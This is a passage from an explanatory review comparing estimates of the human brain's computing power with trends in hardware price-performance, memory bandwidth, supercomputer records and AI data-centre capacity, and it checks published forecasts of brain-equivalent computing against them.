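Nobody knows the right percentage. The visual cortex clearly does much more than classify images, and several experts told Carlsmith that the traditional view of brain regions as specialized for particular tasks is inaccurate. Image classifiers also only partly match real neurons. In one study of V1 in monkeys, a model built from an image classifier explained 51.6% of the explainable variation in firing, the best result at the time. Carlsmith concludes only that the visual cortex provides some weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which comes from counting spikes, is not much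 too low.

### The energy limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasing here means resetting the bit to a known value whatever it was before, so that nothing records the old value. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, this comes to

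**1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit**

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives a limit of 1.6 × 10²² bits a second, but this is based on an energy of 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, less than half the correct value. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on how much machine cognition a given energy supply could support, gives 3.48 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule at 300 kelvins. At 20 watts, that is 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, in line with the lower figure.

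To turn this into a limit on FLOP/s, we have to assume how much useful work the brain gets from each erased bit. If a computer could always do that work with one FLOP or less, 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. One FLOP per erased bit seems generous, because a FLOP normally erases several bits. For example, adding two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into at most 9, which erases at least 7 unless the computer keeps a copy of the inputs. If the brain's basic operations each erased about that many bits, its energy would be enough for only about 10²¹ of them a second.

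The assumption could still be wrong, because a computation can in principle run reversibly, keeping enough information at each step to undo it. Landauer's principle then sets no minimum energy per step. The brain is warm and noisy, so it is unlikely to do much computation of this kind, but the principle alone does not rule it out. Carlsmith thinks the computing power needed to match the brain is probably below the energy limit, and some of the experts he consulted were quite confident of this. But he does not consider the method conclusive, and some of the arguments that persuade him do not depend directly on Landauer's principle.

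The brain also spends much of its energy on things other than signalling. According to figures Sandberg takes from Lennie, about 13% of the energy goes to spikes, about 1% to moving calcium and releasing and recycling chemical transmitters, and 38% to maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and glia. Counting only the 14% spent on signalling would lower the limit to about 9 × 10²⁰ bits a second. Leaving out the resting voltage is debatable, since a neuron could not fire without it.

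### How close the brain comes to the limit

The limit is a ceiling, and the brain's actual computation could be far below it. Sandberg's paper contains arguments for two very different answers.

In one calculation, Sandberg applies the detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model to every synapse, which takes 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse. With 100 billion neurons and 8,000 synapses per neuron, the total is about 10²¹ FLOP/s. He found that the energy limit was only 16.6 times higher, but with the correct energy per bit it is only about 7 times higher. A computer that erased a few digits in each operation would already be at the limit, so by this estimate synapses compute very efficiently.

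The calculation assumes that a synapse does as much computing as a detailed simulation of it would take. This could be a huge overestimate, just as the same assumption would hugely overestimate the computing a V100 does. Sandberg himself points out that Izhikevich's simpler neuron model needs about a hundredth as many operations.

Sandberg's other calculation uses the rate at which a network of neurons loses information as it runs. Monteforte and Wolf found that a simple model network loses about one bit each time a neuron spikes. If each neuron spiked once per second, 100 billion neurons would lose 10¹¹ bits a second. Erasing bits at that rate requires at least about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, so the brain would be using nearly 100 billion times the minimum. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, since a real neuron may do much more than the model.

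His two results differ by a factor of about ten billion, mostly because they rest on different definitions of the brain's computation. Ma and Guo's claim that the brain works close to the maximum possible efficiency belongs with the first result.

Energy gives a more useful estimate when the calculation uses the energy of a signal in living tissue instead of the physical minimum. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made such an estimate in 1989. He assumed 10 watts of usable power and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules to move a signal past one gap in an axon's insulation, which allows 2 × 10¹⁵ such steps a second. He took this to be roughly the number of synaptic operations a second and settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶. Karlheinz Meier's energy budget adds up to 20 watts. Half goes to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving about one signal a second at 10⁻¹⁴ joules, and half to 100 billion neurons, each firing once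 a second at 10⁻¹⁰ joules. These budgets are a good check on firing rates, but they don't show how many FLOP it takes to replace one signal.

The brain's low energy use is also poor evidence that computers cannot match its abilities. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 trillion watts. Sandberg calculates that this implies 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second at the average efficiency of computers then, well above most estimates for the brain. Sharma assumes that AI hardware in 2026 can sustain about 10¹² FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a machine performing 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would need 10,000 watts, which is 500 times what the brain uses but a billionth of Krauss's figure.

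### Communication instead of arithmetic

Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, proposed measuring the brain in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. This unit comes from a test in which a computer builds a large network of points joined by lines, called edges, and searches it. The score is the number of edges the computer follows each second. Neurons and synapses form such a network, and each spike that crosses a synapse follows one edge.

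Grace prefers TEPS to FLOP/s because large computers are often limited by how quickly data arrives, not by how fast they can do arithmetic. The brain also devotes a lot of its resources to communication, so communication may limit it too. If so, a computer could match the brain in FLOP/s long before it matched the brain in communication, which is harder. In the CerebroSim run, for example, the computer's useful speed fell far short of its rated speed.

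Grace estimated the brain's TEPS by multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴. Sequoia, the best computer on the test in 2015, scored 2.3 × 10¹³, so the estimate for the brain ranges from roughly equal to Sequoia's score to about thirty times as high.

The measure changes what computers have to achieve, but Grace still estimates the brain's performance by counting synaptic events. The calculation is the same as in the previous section, except that each spike crossing a synapse counts as one edge instead of 1 to 100 FLOP. Her inputs are nearly the same as Carlsmith's, so her result falls within his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes crossing synapses each second. Carlsmith discusses communication only briefly and says he has not vetted estimates of this kind.

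### The estimates compared

*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) summarizes two estimates from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. To estimate the computation needed to emulate the brain, Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁶ synaptic transactions a second by 1,000 calculations per transaction, which gives 10¹⁹ calculations a second. He thought 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to match what the brain's regions do, because working models of brain regions need far less computation than the regions' neural components would suggest.

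Recent papers that need a value for the brain's computing power tend to take one from earlier work. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) projects how many AI systems with mind-like traits could exist by 2050 and uses 10¹⁵, citing Carlsmith. Sharma uses 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and cites reviews that count synaptic events.

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
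|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | Energy cost of a nerve signal | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapses and signals | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 2005, for function | Models of brain regions | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005, for emulation | Synaptic transactions | 10¹⁹ |
| Grace, 2015 | Synapses and spikes | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Synapses and spikes | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
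| Carlsmith, 2020 | Neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Ma and Guo, 2025 | Simulated clusters of neurons | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ |
| Shiller, 2026 | Carlsmith's preferred figure | 10¹⁵ |
| Sharma, 2026 | Earlier reviews | 10¹⁶ |
| Landauer limit at 20 watts | Physics | at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures |

Many of these figures lie within a factor of ten or a hundred of 10¹⁵, but they are not independent. Shiller's figure adds no evidence to Carlsmith's. The estimates by Bostrom, Grace and Carlsmith, and the reviews behind Sharma's, all rest on the same kind of synapse count. The 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s that AI Impacts used in 2017 may rest on one too. Both ends of that range are a little over 500 times those of Grace's TEPS range, which suggests that AI Impacts converted one range into the other.

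Moravec's estimate is the clearest exception, since he used robot-vision programs and the size of the retina. But it ranges from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ depending on how one scales it up, and later retina models, scaled in the same ways, give results at least 10,000 times higher. Its overlap with the range for synapses is only mildly reassuring, because that range itself covers four orders of magnitude.

The spread of the estimates also depends on which ones a forecaster collects. Sandberg reports that the estimates AI Impacts had gathered had a median of 10¹⁸. Using that figure instead of 10¹⁵ would make the forecast date for brain-equivalent computing about 20 years later if price-performance doubled every two years.

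## How fast computing power becomes cheaper

The examples so far have assumed that price-performance doubles every two years. Measured doubling times range from about one year to almost five, partly because the pace has changed and partly because forecasters have measured different things. People often use the name "Moore's law" loosely for any of five trends:

| Trend | What grows | Doubling time |
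|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Transistors on a given area of chip | About 2 years, by Moore's law |
| Chip speed | Clock cycles per second | Largely stalled |
| Performance per chip | FLOP/s of one processor | 1.4 to 2.3 years |
| Price-performance | FLOP/s per dollar | 1.7 to 3 years in most data since 2006 |
| Largest system | FLOP/s of the biggest AI machine | 7 to 9 months |

Strictly, Moore's law describes only transistor density. Denser chips tend to help the other trends, but a new chip can be both faster and more expensive, and a company can build a bigger system just by buying more chips. The formula for the date when a fixed budget will buy brain-equivalent computing uses price-performance.

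### Estimates of price-performance

Bostrom's doubling times of 12 to 18 months amount to a tenfold gain every three to five years, which roughly matches the historical record. AI Impacts (2017) found that computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years. The average over 75 years was only tenfold every eight years, so the forecasters of the 1990s were extrapolating from an unusually fast period.

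Some of the evidence for fast growth was also weak. A Wikipedia list of prices, discussed in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, implies a tenfold gain in computing per dollar every three years after 1997. But its price for 2015 was less than a tenth of the lowest price AI Impacts could find.

AI Impacts found a much slower rate for 2011 to 2017 alone. It collected launch prices and theoretical peak speeds, mostly for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for drawing images that now do much of the world's AI computing. At the cheapest prices available, computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 10 to 16 years, which means it doubled about every three to five years. Archived results from Passmark, a site that ranks graphics cards by its own speed test, gave a doubling time of 3.7 years. AI Impacts warned that it had caught many of its errors by noticing implausible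 results, so any remaining errors would probably be harder to notice.

In 2022 the research institute Epoch AI analysed 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the 26 models that researchers had used in well-known machine-learning work. The second figure is less certain, with a 95% interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch suspected that the faster rate partly reflected laboratories choosing better GPUs, and settled on an overall doubling time of about 2.5 years.

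Much of the gap between Epoch and AI Impacts comes from which GPUs they counted. Epoch's main figure includes every GPU model, good value or not. When Epoch kept only the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years. That is a tenfold gain in 9.8 years, almost the same as the fast end of AI Impacts' range. The best price-performance available is arguably the right measure for forecasting when brain-equivalent computing will first become affordable, as long as the chip also has enough memory.

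In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing. They found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly than before the mid-2010s. The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues against using doubling times of two to three years for prediction, because Kurzweil's plot, extended to 2023, shows a consistent trend since 1900. However, a decade of slower progress could easily be missed on a plot that covers more than a century.

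Epoch AI's more recent estimate covers AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, Epoch divided the total performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them, so popular chips count for more. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, a doubling time of 1.7 years (90% interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years).

Three years is a short period for measuring a trend that moves in jumps. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then sped up to roughly a doubling per year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The total gain from the first quarter to the last was 2.5-fold, an average of about 40% a year, so the estimated growth rate depends on how one fits a line through the jump.

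Export rules affected the average too. The H20, a chip Nvidia designed mainly to satisfy US export restrictions, offered about a third as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. Spending on the H20 fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.2 billion in the third. That drop would have raised the average even if no chip had improved.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied a narrower range of chips over a longer period: 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31% for 32-bit. They did not adjust prices for inflation, which makes progress look slightly slower, and they left about a third of the GPUs out of this calculation because they had no reliable price for them.

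| Estimate | What it tracks | Doubling time, years | Tenfold gain, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Assumed growth of hardware | 1 to 1.5 | 3 to 5 |
| AI Impacts, 25 years to 2017 | Computing power per dollar | 1.2 | 4 |
| AI Impacts, 2011–2017 | Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit | 3 to 5 | 10 to 16 |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | All GPUs, 32-bit | 2.46 | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | Machine-learning GPUs, 32-bit | 2.07 | 6.9 |
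| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | AI chips bought, adjusted for number format | 1.7 | 5.8 |

A doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years fits most of the evidence since 2006. The 1.7-year figure may mark a lasting acceleration, but its interval extends to 2.3 years, within that range, and the estimate relies heavily on one generation of chips.

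### Number formats

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A 32-bit format can represent about four billion values, a 16-bit format about 65,000, and a 4-bit format only 16. Shorter numbers take less memory and need simpler circuits, and halving their length usually doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit floating-point arithmetic in 2016 and for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic in 2024.

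In 2017 Nvidia also introduced Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in a single operation. The first version performed 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. Tensor Cores speed up neural networks, which consist largely of multiplying such grids, but are little help to programs that do other kinds of calculation.

"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, shows how much these changes can inflate a trend. In 2024 Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second to 20,000 trillion. The first figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the second is for 4-bit arithmetic with "sparsity", a feature that doubles the quoted speed if at least two of every four numbers are zero. The shorter format accounts for a factor of about four and sparsity for another two, so the like-for-like gain was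 about 130-fold.

Growth estimates also depend on how researchers group operations. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) found that 16-bit performance per chip grew by 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62%. Rahman's data, from Epoch, cover many manufacturers and count Tensor Core performance separately from ordinary arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two, so the switch to Tensor Cores adds to their growth rate. They also use the 32-bit speed of chips made before 2016 as their 16-bit speed, since those chips had no 16-bit hardware. This is reasonable for someone running neural networks, but it means part of the growth comes from a redesign that engineers can't repeat.

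Epoch's estimate for 2023 to 2025 multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a chip doesn't score higher for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The adjustment isn't perfect, because Nvidia's B300 performs 3.1 times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones and so scores about 55% higher at 4 bits.

Some use of shorter numbers seems fair when comparing computers with the brain. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be precise enough to add up a neuron's inputs, so a comparison in 32-bit FLOP/s may understate what modern hardware can do. But an operation on 4-bit numbers processes less information than one on 8-bit numbers, and a program may lose accuracy or need longer formats for some steps. The gain is also limited, because going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. According to Epoch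 AI, earlier formats took three to four years to reach widespread use.

Chipmakers also reduce performance in longer number formats to make room for shorter ones. The 64-bit performance of Nvidia's top GPUs peaked in 2022 and has since fallen, which matters for scientific simulations that need 64-bit precision.

Quoted operation counts can also understate progress. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

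### Memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between the memory and the processor each second. It limits the speed of programs that use each number only once after fetching it, because the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. It hardly matters for programs that use each number many times.

Memory bandwidth has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Nvidia's 2016 P100 could perform about 26 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. That ratio of operations to bytes grew by 32.5% a year across all the GPUs, so a typical chip nine years later would need to perform about 12 times as many operations per byte to run at full speed.

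The gap between how fast chips can compute and how fast they can get data has been widening for decades. *AI and Memory Wall (2024)* reports that the peak computing speed of server-grade AI hardware grew 60,000-fold over 20 years, while memory bandwidth grew 100-fold and bandwidth between chips grew 30-fold. Latency, the delay before requested data arrives, has been even harder to improve than bandwidth.

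Forecasts could change a lot if memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, is the limit. Among Nvidia's GPUs, bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about 31 years, compared with 6.7 years for 16-bit arithmetic. The comparison somewhat understates memory's progress, because the price covers the whole GPU and has risen partly to pay for faster arithmetic. Still, a forecaster who counts only FLOP/s is tracking the part of the machine that has improved fastest. Bandwidth can limit a program that simulates spikes reaching synapses, because the program may use each synaptic weight only once per spike. It also limits how fast language models generate text.

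### Cheaper computing and larger budgets

The performance of the largest AI machines has grown much faster than performance per dollar because companies have also spent more on them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar improved about 32% a year, close to the rates for individual GPUs. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 70% of the growth in performance came from larger budgets.

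Summit, the leading system in 2019, cost about $200 million and could perform 3.5 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit FLOP/s. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, which cost an estimated $7 billion and could perform 2 × 10²⁰. Colossus was 57 times as fast but cost 35 times as much, so performance per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.6. These costs are uncertain. Pilz and colleagues expect most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of three, and public projects like Summit often get larger discounts.

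Growth in the largest sites has since sped up. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s to 760,000 by May 2026, and developers plan a site with 3.7 million by the start of 2028. Epoch AI also found that the total AI computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

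Bigger budgets bring forward the date when a machine first matches a brain, but they don't directly improve a $1,000 computer. They can help indirectly, since higher sales pay for chip development.

### Prospects to the late 2030s

Small differences in growth rate add up over the 12 years from the end of 2025. Price-performance would improve about 130-fold if it doubled every 1.7 years, 30-fold if it doubled every 2.46 years, and ninefold if it doubled every 3.7 years.

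One obstacle is the size of chips. Nvidia's GPUs have approached the largest area that manufacturing equipment can print as a single piece, so the company now joins two pieces into one processor. This raises performance per chip even if each piece is no better than before, but it improves price-performance only if the pieces get cheaper or denser, although smaller pieces have fewer defects. Packing more computing into each processor also produces more heat. The power rating of Nvidia's top data-centre GPUs rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. *AI+HW 2035 (2026)* describes stacking memory and processors in three dimensions as essential to easing the memory bottleneck, but lists power and heat among the constraints on future systems.

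Chips could become far more energy-efficient before reaching physical limits. At peak speed, Colossus used about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² joules per 16-bit FLOP, some 500 million times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit. Even if each FLOP has to erase several dozen bits, the gap is more than ten-million-fold. It is unclear whether engineers can close much of it at a reasonable price. The energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by 34% a year between 2019 and 2025, almost entirely because of better chips.

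Pilz and colleagues expect electricity supply to be the main limit on the largest systems. If the trends they identify continued, the leading machine in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Companies could get around this limit by spreading a job over several sites. Electricity has a smaller effect on price-performance for now. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, three years of electricity for Colossus would cost about $0.8 billion, compared with $7 billion for the hardware. But standard price-performance figures, including Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), leave out electricity, so they will become more misleading if chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient.

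Memory may be a tighter constraint on price. It now makes up nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Fetching data from a separate memory chip also takes about 100 times as much energy as fetching it from within the processor. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models (2026)* forecasts that future gains will come more from moving less data than from adding FLOP/s. Manufacturers are working on HBM4, memory with a connection twice as wide as the previous generation's, and on chips that do some processing inside the memory.

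Specialised chips could keep prices falling even if transistors improve more slowly. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, a processor built for neural networks, offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 and 2.5 times that of its GB300. However, Epoch's price for the TPU is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's large profit margin. Part of the TPU's advantage would disappear if Google sold it at a similar margin. Competition could also force Nvidia to cut its prices, but that would be a one-time gain. *Heterogeneous Computing (2026)* argues for combining different kinds of hardware, because AI agents vary widely in how much arithmetic they need relative to memory. A specialised chip may be excellent value for today's neural networks but much less useful for a brain-like program that works differently.

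Demand could raise the price of computing power. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that a shortage was probably near, which would make the best models more expensive to use even as hardware improved. Spending also can't keep multiplying for long. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year and thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

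## The dates forecast and where hardware stands now

Published dates for brain-equivalent computing range from 2004 to 2087, depending on the figures forecasters chose for the brain, hardware growth and the budget. Hardware has since passed many of the levels they named, so we can check their hardware extrapolations against real machines. No test shows when a computer has matched a brain's computing power, so we can't check their brain estimates the same way.

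### The published dates

In 1998 Moravec expected computers suitable for humanlike robots to appear in the 2020s. His target was 10¹⁴ instructions a second for $1,000. Personal computers costing a few thousand dollars had just passed 10⁸, so the gap was about a millionfold, or 20 doublings. Performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months, which would close the gap by about 2018. At the 18-month doubling time of the 1980s, the gap would close by about 2028. Moravec thought the pace could last. Engineers had warned in the mid-1970s that chips were close to their limits, but progress had then sped up.

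By 2009 he was less optimistic. He wrote that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years (quoted in Grace, 2015). Home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS by then, so his estimate implies that their speed would double every 1.5 to 2.3 years.

In December 1997, the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom projected that supercomputers would reach Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁴, between 2004 and 2008, and his own estimate, 10¹⁷, between 2015 and 2024. The second range falls after about 2012, beyond which he doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power.

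Kurzweil gave two dates that people often confuse. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by around 2020. His better-known date of 2029 is for machines with human-level intelligence, which also need the right software.

A post from the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, reprints a forecast from J. Storrs Hall's 2007 book *Beyond AI*. Hall also put the brain at 10¹⁶ operations a second. A top-end personal computer performed about 10¹¹, and he assumed that computing power at a given price grew about 300-fold (10²·⁵) every decade. At that rate, closing the gap of five orders of magnitude would take 20 years, which put cheap human-level computing in the late 2020s. However, he thought much less computing power would probably be enough. His best guess was 10¹³·⁵ operations a second, which he expected $1,000 to buy around 2020.

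Two years later Hall wrote that he had underestimated graphics chips. Cards costing about $500 could already perform about 2 × 10¹² operations a second, and he thought a machine of the size he wanted was within a hobbyist's reach. Reaching 10¹³·⁵ operations a second would have taken 16 of these cards, costing about $8,000 in total.

In her April comparison, Grace expressed several estimates of the brain's computing power as hourly running costs at 2015 prices. Moravec's estimate, which she converted to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, came to $3 an hour, and Kurzweil's, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, came to $1,000. The three levels of brain emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom had described in 2008, at 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, came to $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. If computing got ten times cheaper every four years, as she assumed, hardware matching Moravec's estimate had cost less than a $100-an-hour worker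 since about 2009. Hardware matching Kurzweil's would do so from about 2019, and hardware for the three emulations would do so at dates between 2027 and 2055.

Sandberg and Bostrom had made their own projections of when a $1 million project could afford each of the three levels. The dates were 2019, 2033 and 2044 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, and 2042, 2068 and 2087 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. The choice between these two plausible trends moved the date for the simplest emulation by 23 years.

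In May 2015 Grace repeated the exercise with TEPS, which measures communication instead of arithmetic. Matching the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour at the time. She expected the price to fall to $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029, again assuming a tenfold improvement every four years, though she called this rate a "fairly wild guess" for TEPS.

In 2017 AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that hardware could already match the brain for what a human costs, a 45% chance that it would first do so between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would take longer. These odds come from running the formula with full probability distributions for the inputs, rather than only their extremes as in the simpler version. With AI Impacts' preferred range for the brain, the result ran from 14 years in the past to 22 years in the future. With a much wider set of brain estimates, it ran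 from 31 years in the past to 99 years in the future. AI Impacts gave the first version 60% of the weight.

| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Doubling time, years | Budget | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 1 | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998, low | 10¹⁴ | 1 to 1.5 | Best supercomputer | 2004–2008 |
| Bostrom, 1998, high | 10¹⁷ | 1 to 1.5 | Best supercomputer | 2015–2024 |
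| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | Shortening over time | $1,000 | About 2020 |
| Hall, 2007 | 10¹⁶ | 1.2 | Personal computer | Late 2020s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10¹⁸ | Two price trends | $1 million | 2019 or 2042 |
| Moravec, 2009 | 10¹⁴ | 1.5 to 2.3 (implied) | Home computer | 2029–2039 |
| Grace, May 2015 | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS | 1.2 | $100 an hour | 2022–2029 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 to 4.7 | $100 an hour | 30% by 2017, 45% by 2040, 25% later |

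### Supercomputers

Forecasts about the largest machines are the easiest to check. The TOP500 project ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The first machine above 10¹⁴ FLOP/s appears in the June 2005 list, the first above 10¹⁵ in June 2008, the first above 10¹⁷ in June 2018 and the first above 10¹⁸ in June 2022. The last column of the table extrapolates from the 1997 record at Bostrom's two growth rates.

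| Level passed | Machine | Score, FLOP/s | Date | Date at a 12- or 18-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | BlueGene/L | 1.37 × 10¹⁴ | June 2005 | 2004 or 2007 |
| 10¹⁵ | Roadrunner | 1.03 × 10¹⁵ | June 2008 | 2007 or 2012 |
| 10¹⁷ | Summit | 1.22 × 10¹⁷ | June 2018 | 2014 or 2022 |
| 10¹⁸ | Frontier | 1.10 × 10¹⁸ | June 2022 | 2017 or 2027 |

All four milestones fell between the two dates. Bostrom's published ranges, which end a year or two later than this arithmetic gives, were also right. The record doubled about every 15 months from 1997 to 2018, which is the middle of the range he assumed. Moravec's expectation for the largest machines was also correct, since Roadrunner reached ten times his figure for the brain within a decade.

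Shorter-range predictions were not always more accurate. In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom reported that IBM expected to have a machine capable of more than 10¹⁵ operations per second by around 2005. IBM's BlueGene/L had reached 2.8 × 10¹⁴ by November 2005, and IBM did not pass 10¹⁵ until Roadrunner in 2008.

Growth has since slowed sharply. LineShine, the Chinese machine that ran CerebroSim, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, twice Frontier's score of four years earlier. It was still first in November, on a list with only 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). One likely reason for the slowdown is that much of the money for very large computers now goes into AI data centres, which rarely enter this ranking and are built for shorter number formats.

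A machine's score also depends on the test. In TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine scores 7.92 × 10¹⁸ on a test that allows shorter numbers, but only 2.2 × 10¹⁶ on HPCG, where the machine spends much of its time moving data. The highest score is 360 times the lowest. The HPCG score is close to the 2.4 × 10¹⁶ that LineShine sustained while simulating a brain-sized network in CerebroSim. For programs of that kind, the world's top-ranked supercomputer has still not reached Bostrom's 10¹⁷.

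Bostrom later considered a more demanding requirement, simulating the whole brain in the detail planned for the Blue Brain project, which modelled each neuron's shape and ion channels. In 2005 he calculated that this would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. That estimate may be too low, because the project expected to need 2.28 × 10¹³ operations a second for 10,000 neurons, which scales to about 2 × 10²⁰ for 10¹¹ neurons. LineShine's main score is one-ninth of Bostrom's estimate and about one-hundredth of the higher figure.

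Supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations a second without humanlike AI arriving. In November 2005, eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* reported that BlueGene/L ran nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. That ratio holds only if the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the claim takes Moravec's estimate as fact. Grace argued in April 2015 that if we knew hardware had already passed the brain's level without incident, we could rule out the idea that hardware was all that mattered. To know that, we would first have to trust the estimate of the brain's computing power.

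### AI chips and data centres

A single chip can now match the speed of a 2008 supercomputer, at least in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI measures data centres in H100-equivalents, one being the peak performance of a single H100. It projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, below the 1.4 million it had given in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

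By November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described Colossus 2 as the world's largest and put a Huawei site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.16 million for Colossus 2. But *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, with 946.

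If we round Colossus 2 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, its peak performance is about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The table converts the performance of this and several other machines into brain-equivalents.

| Hardware | FLOP/s | Brains at 10¹⁴ | Brains at 10¹⁵ | Brains at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| LineShine, HPCG test | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 220 | 22 | 0.2 |
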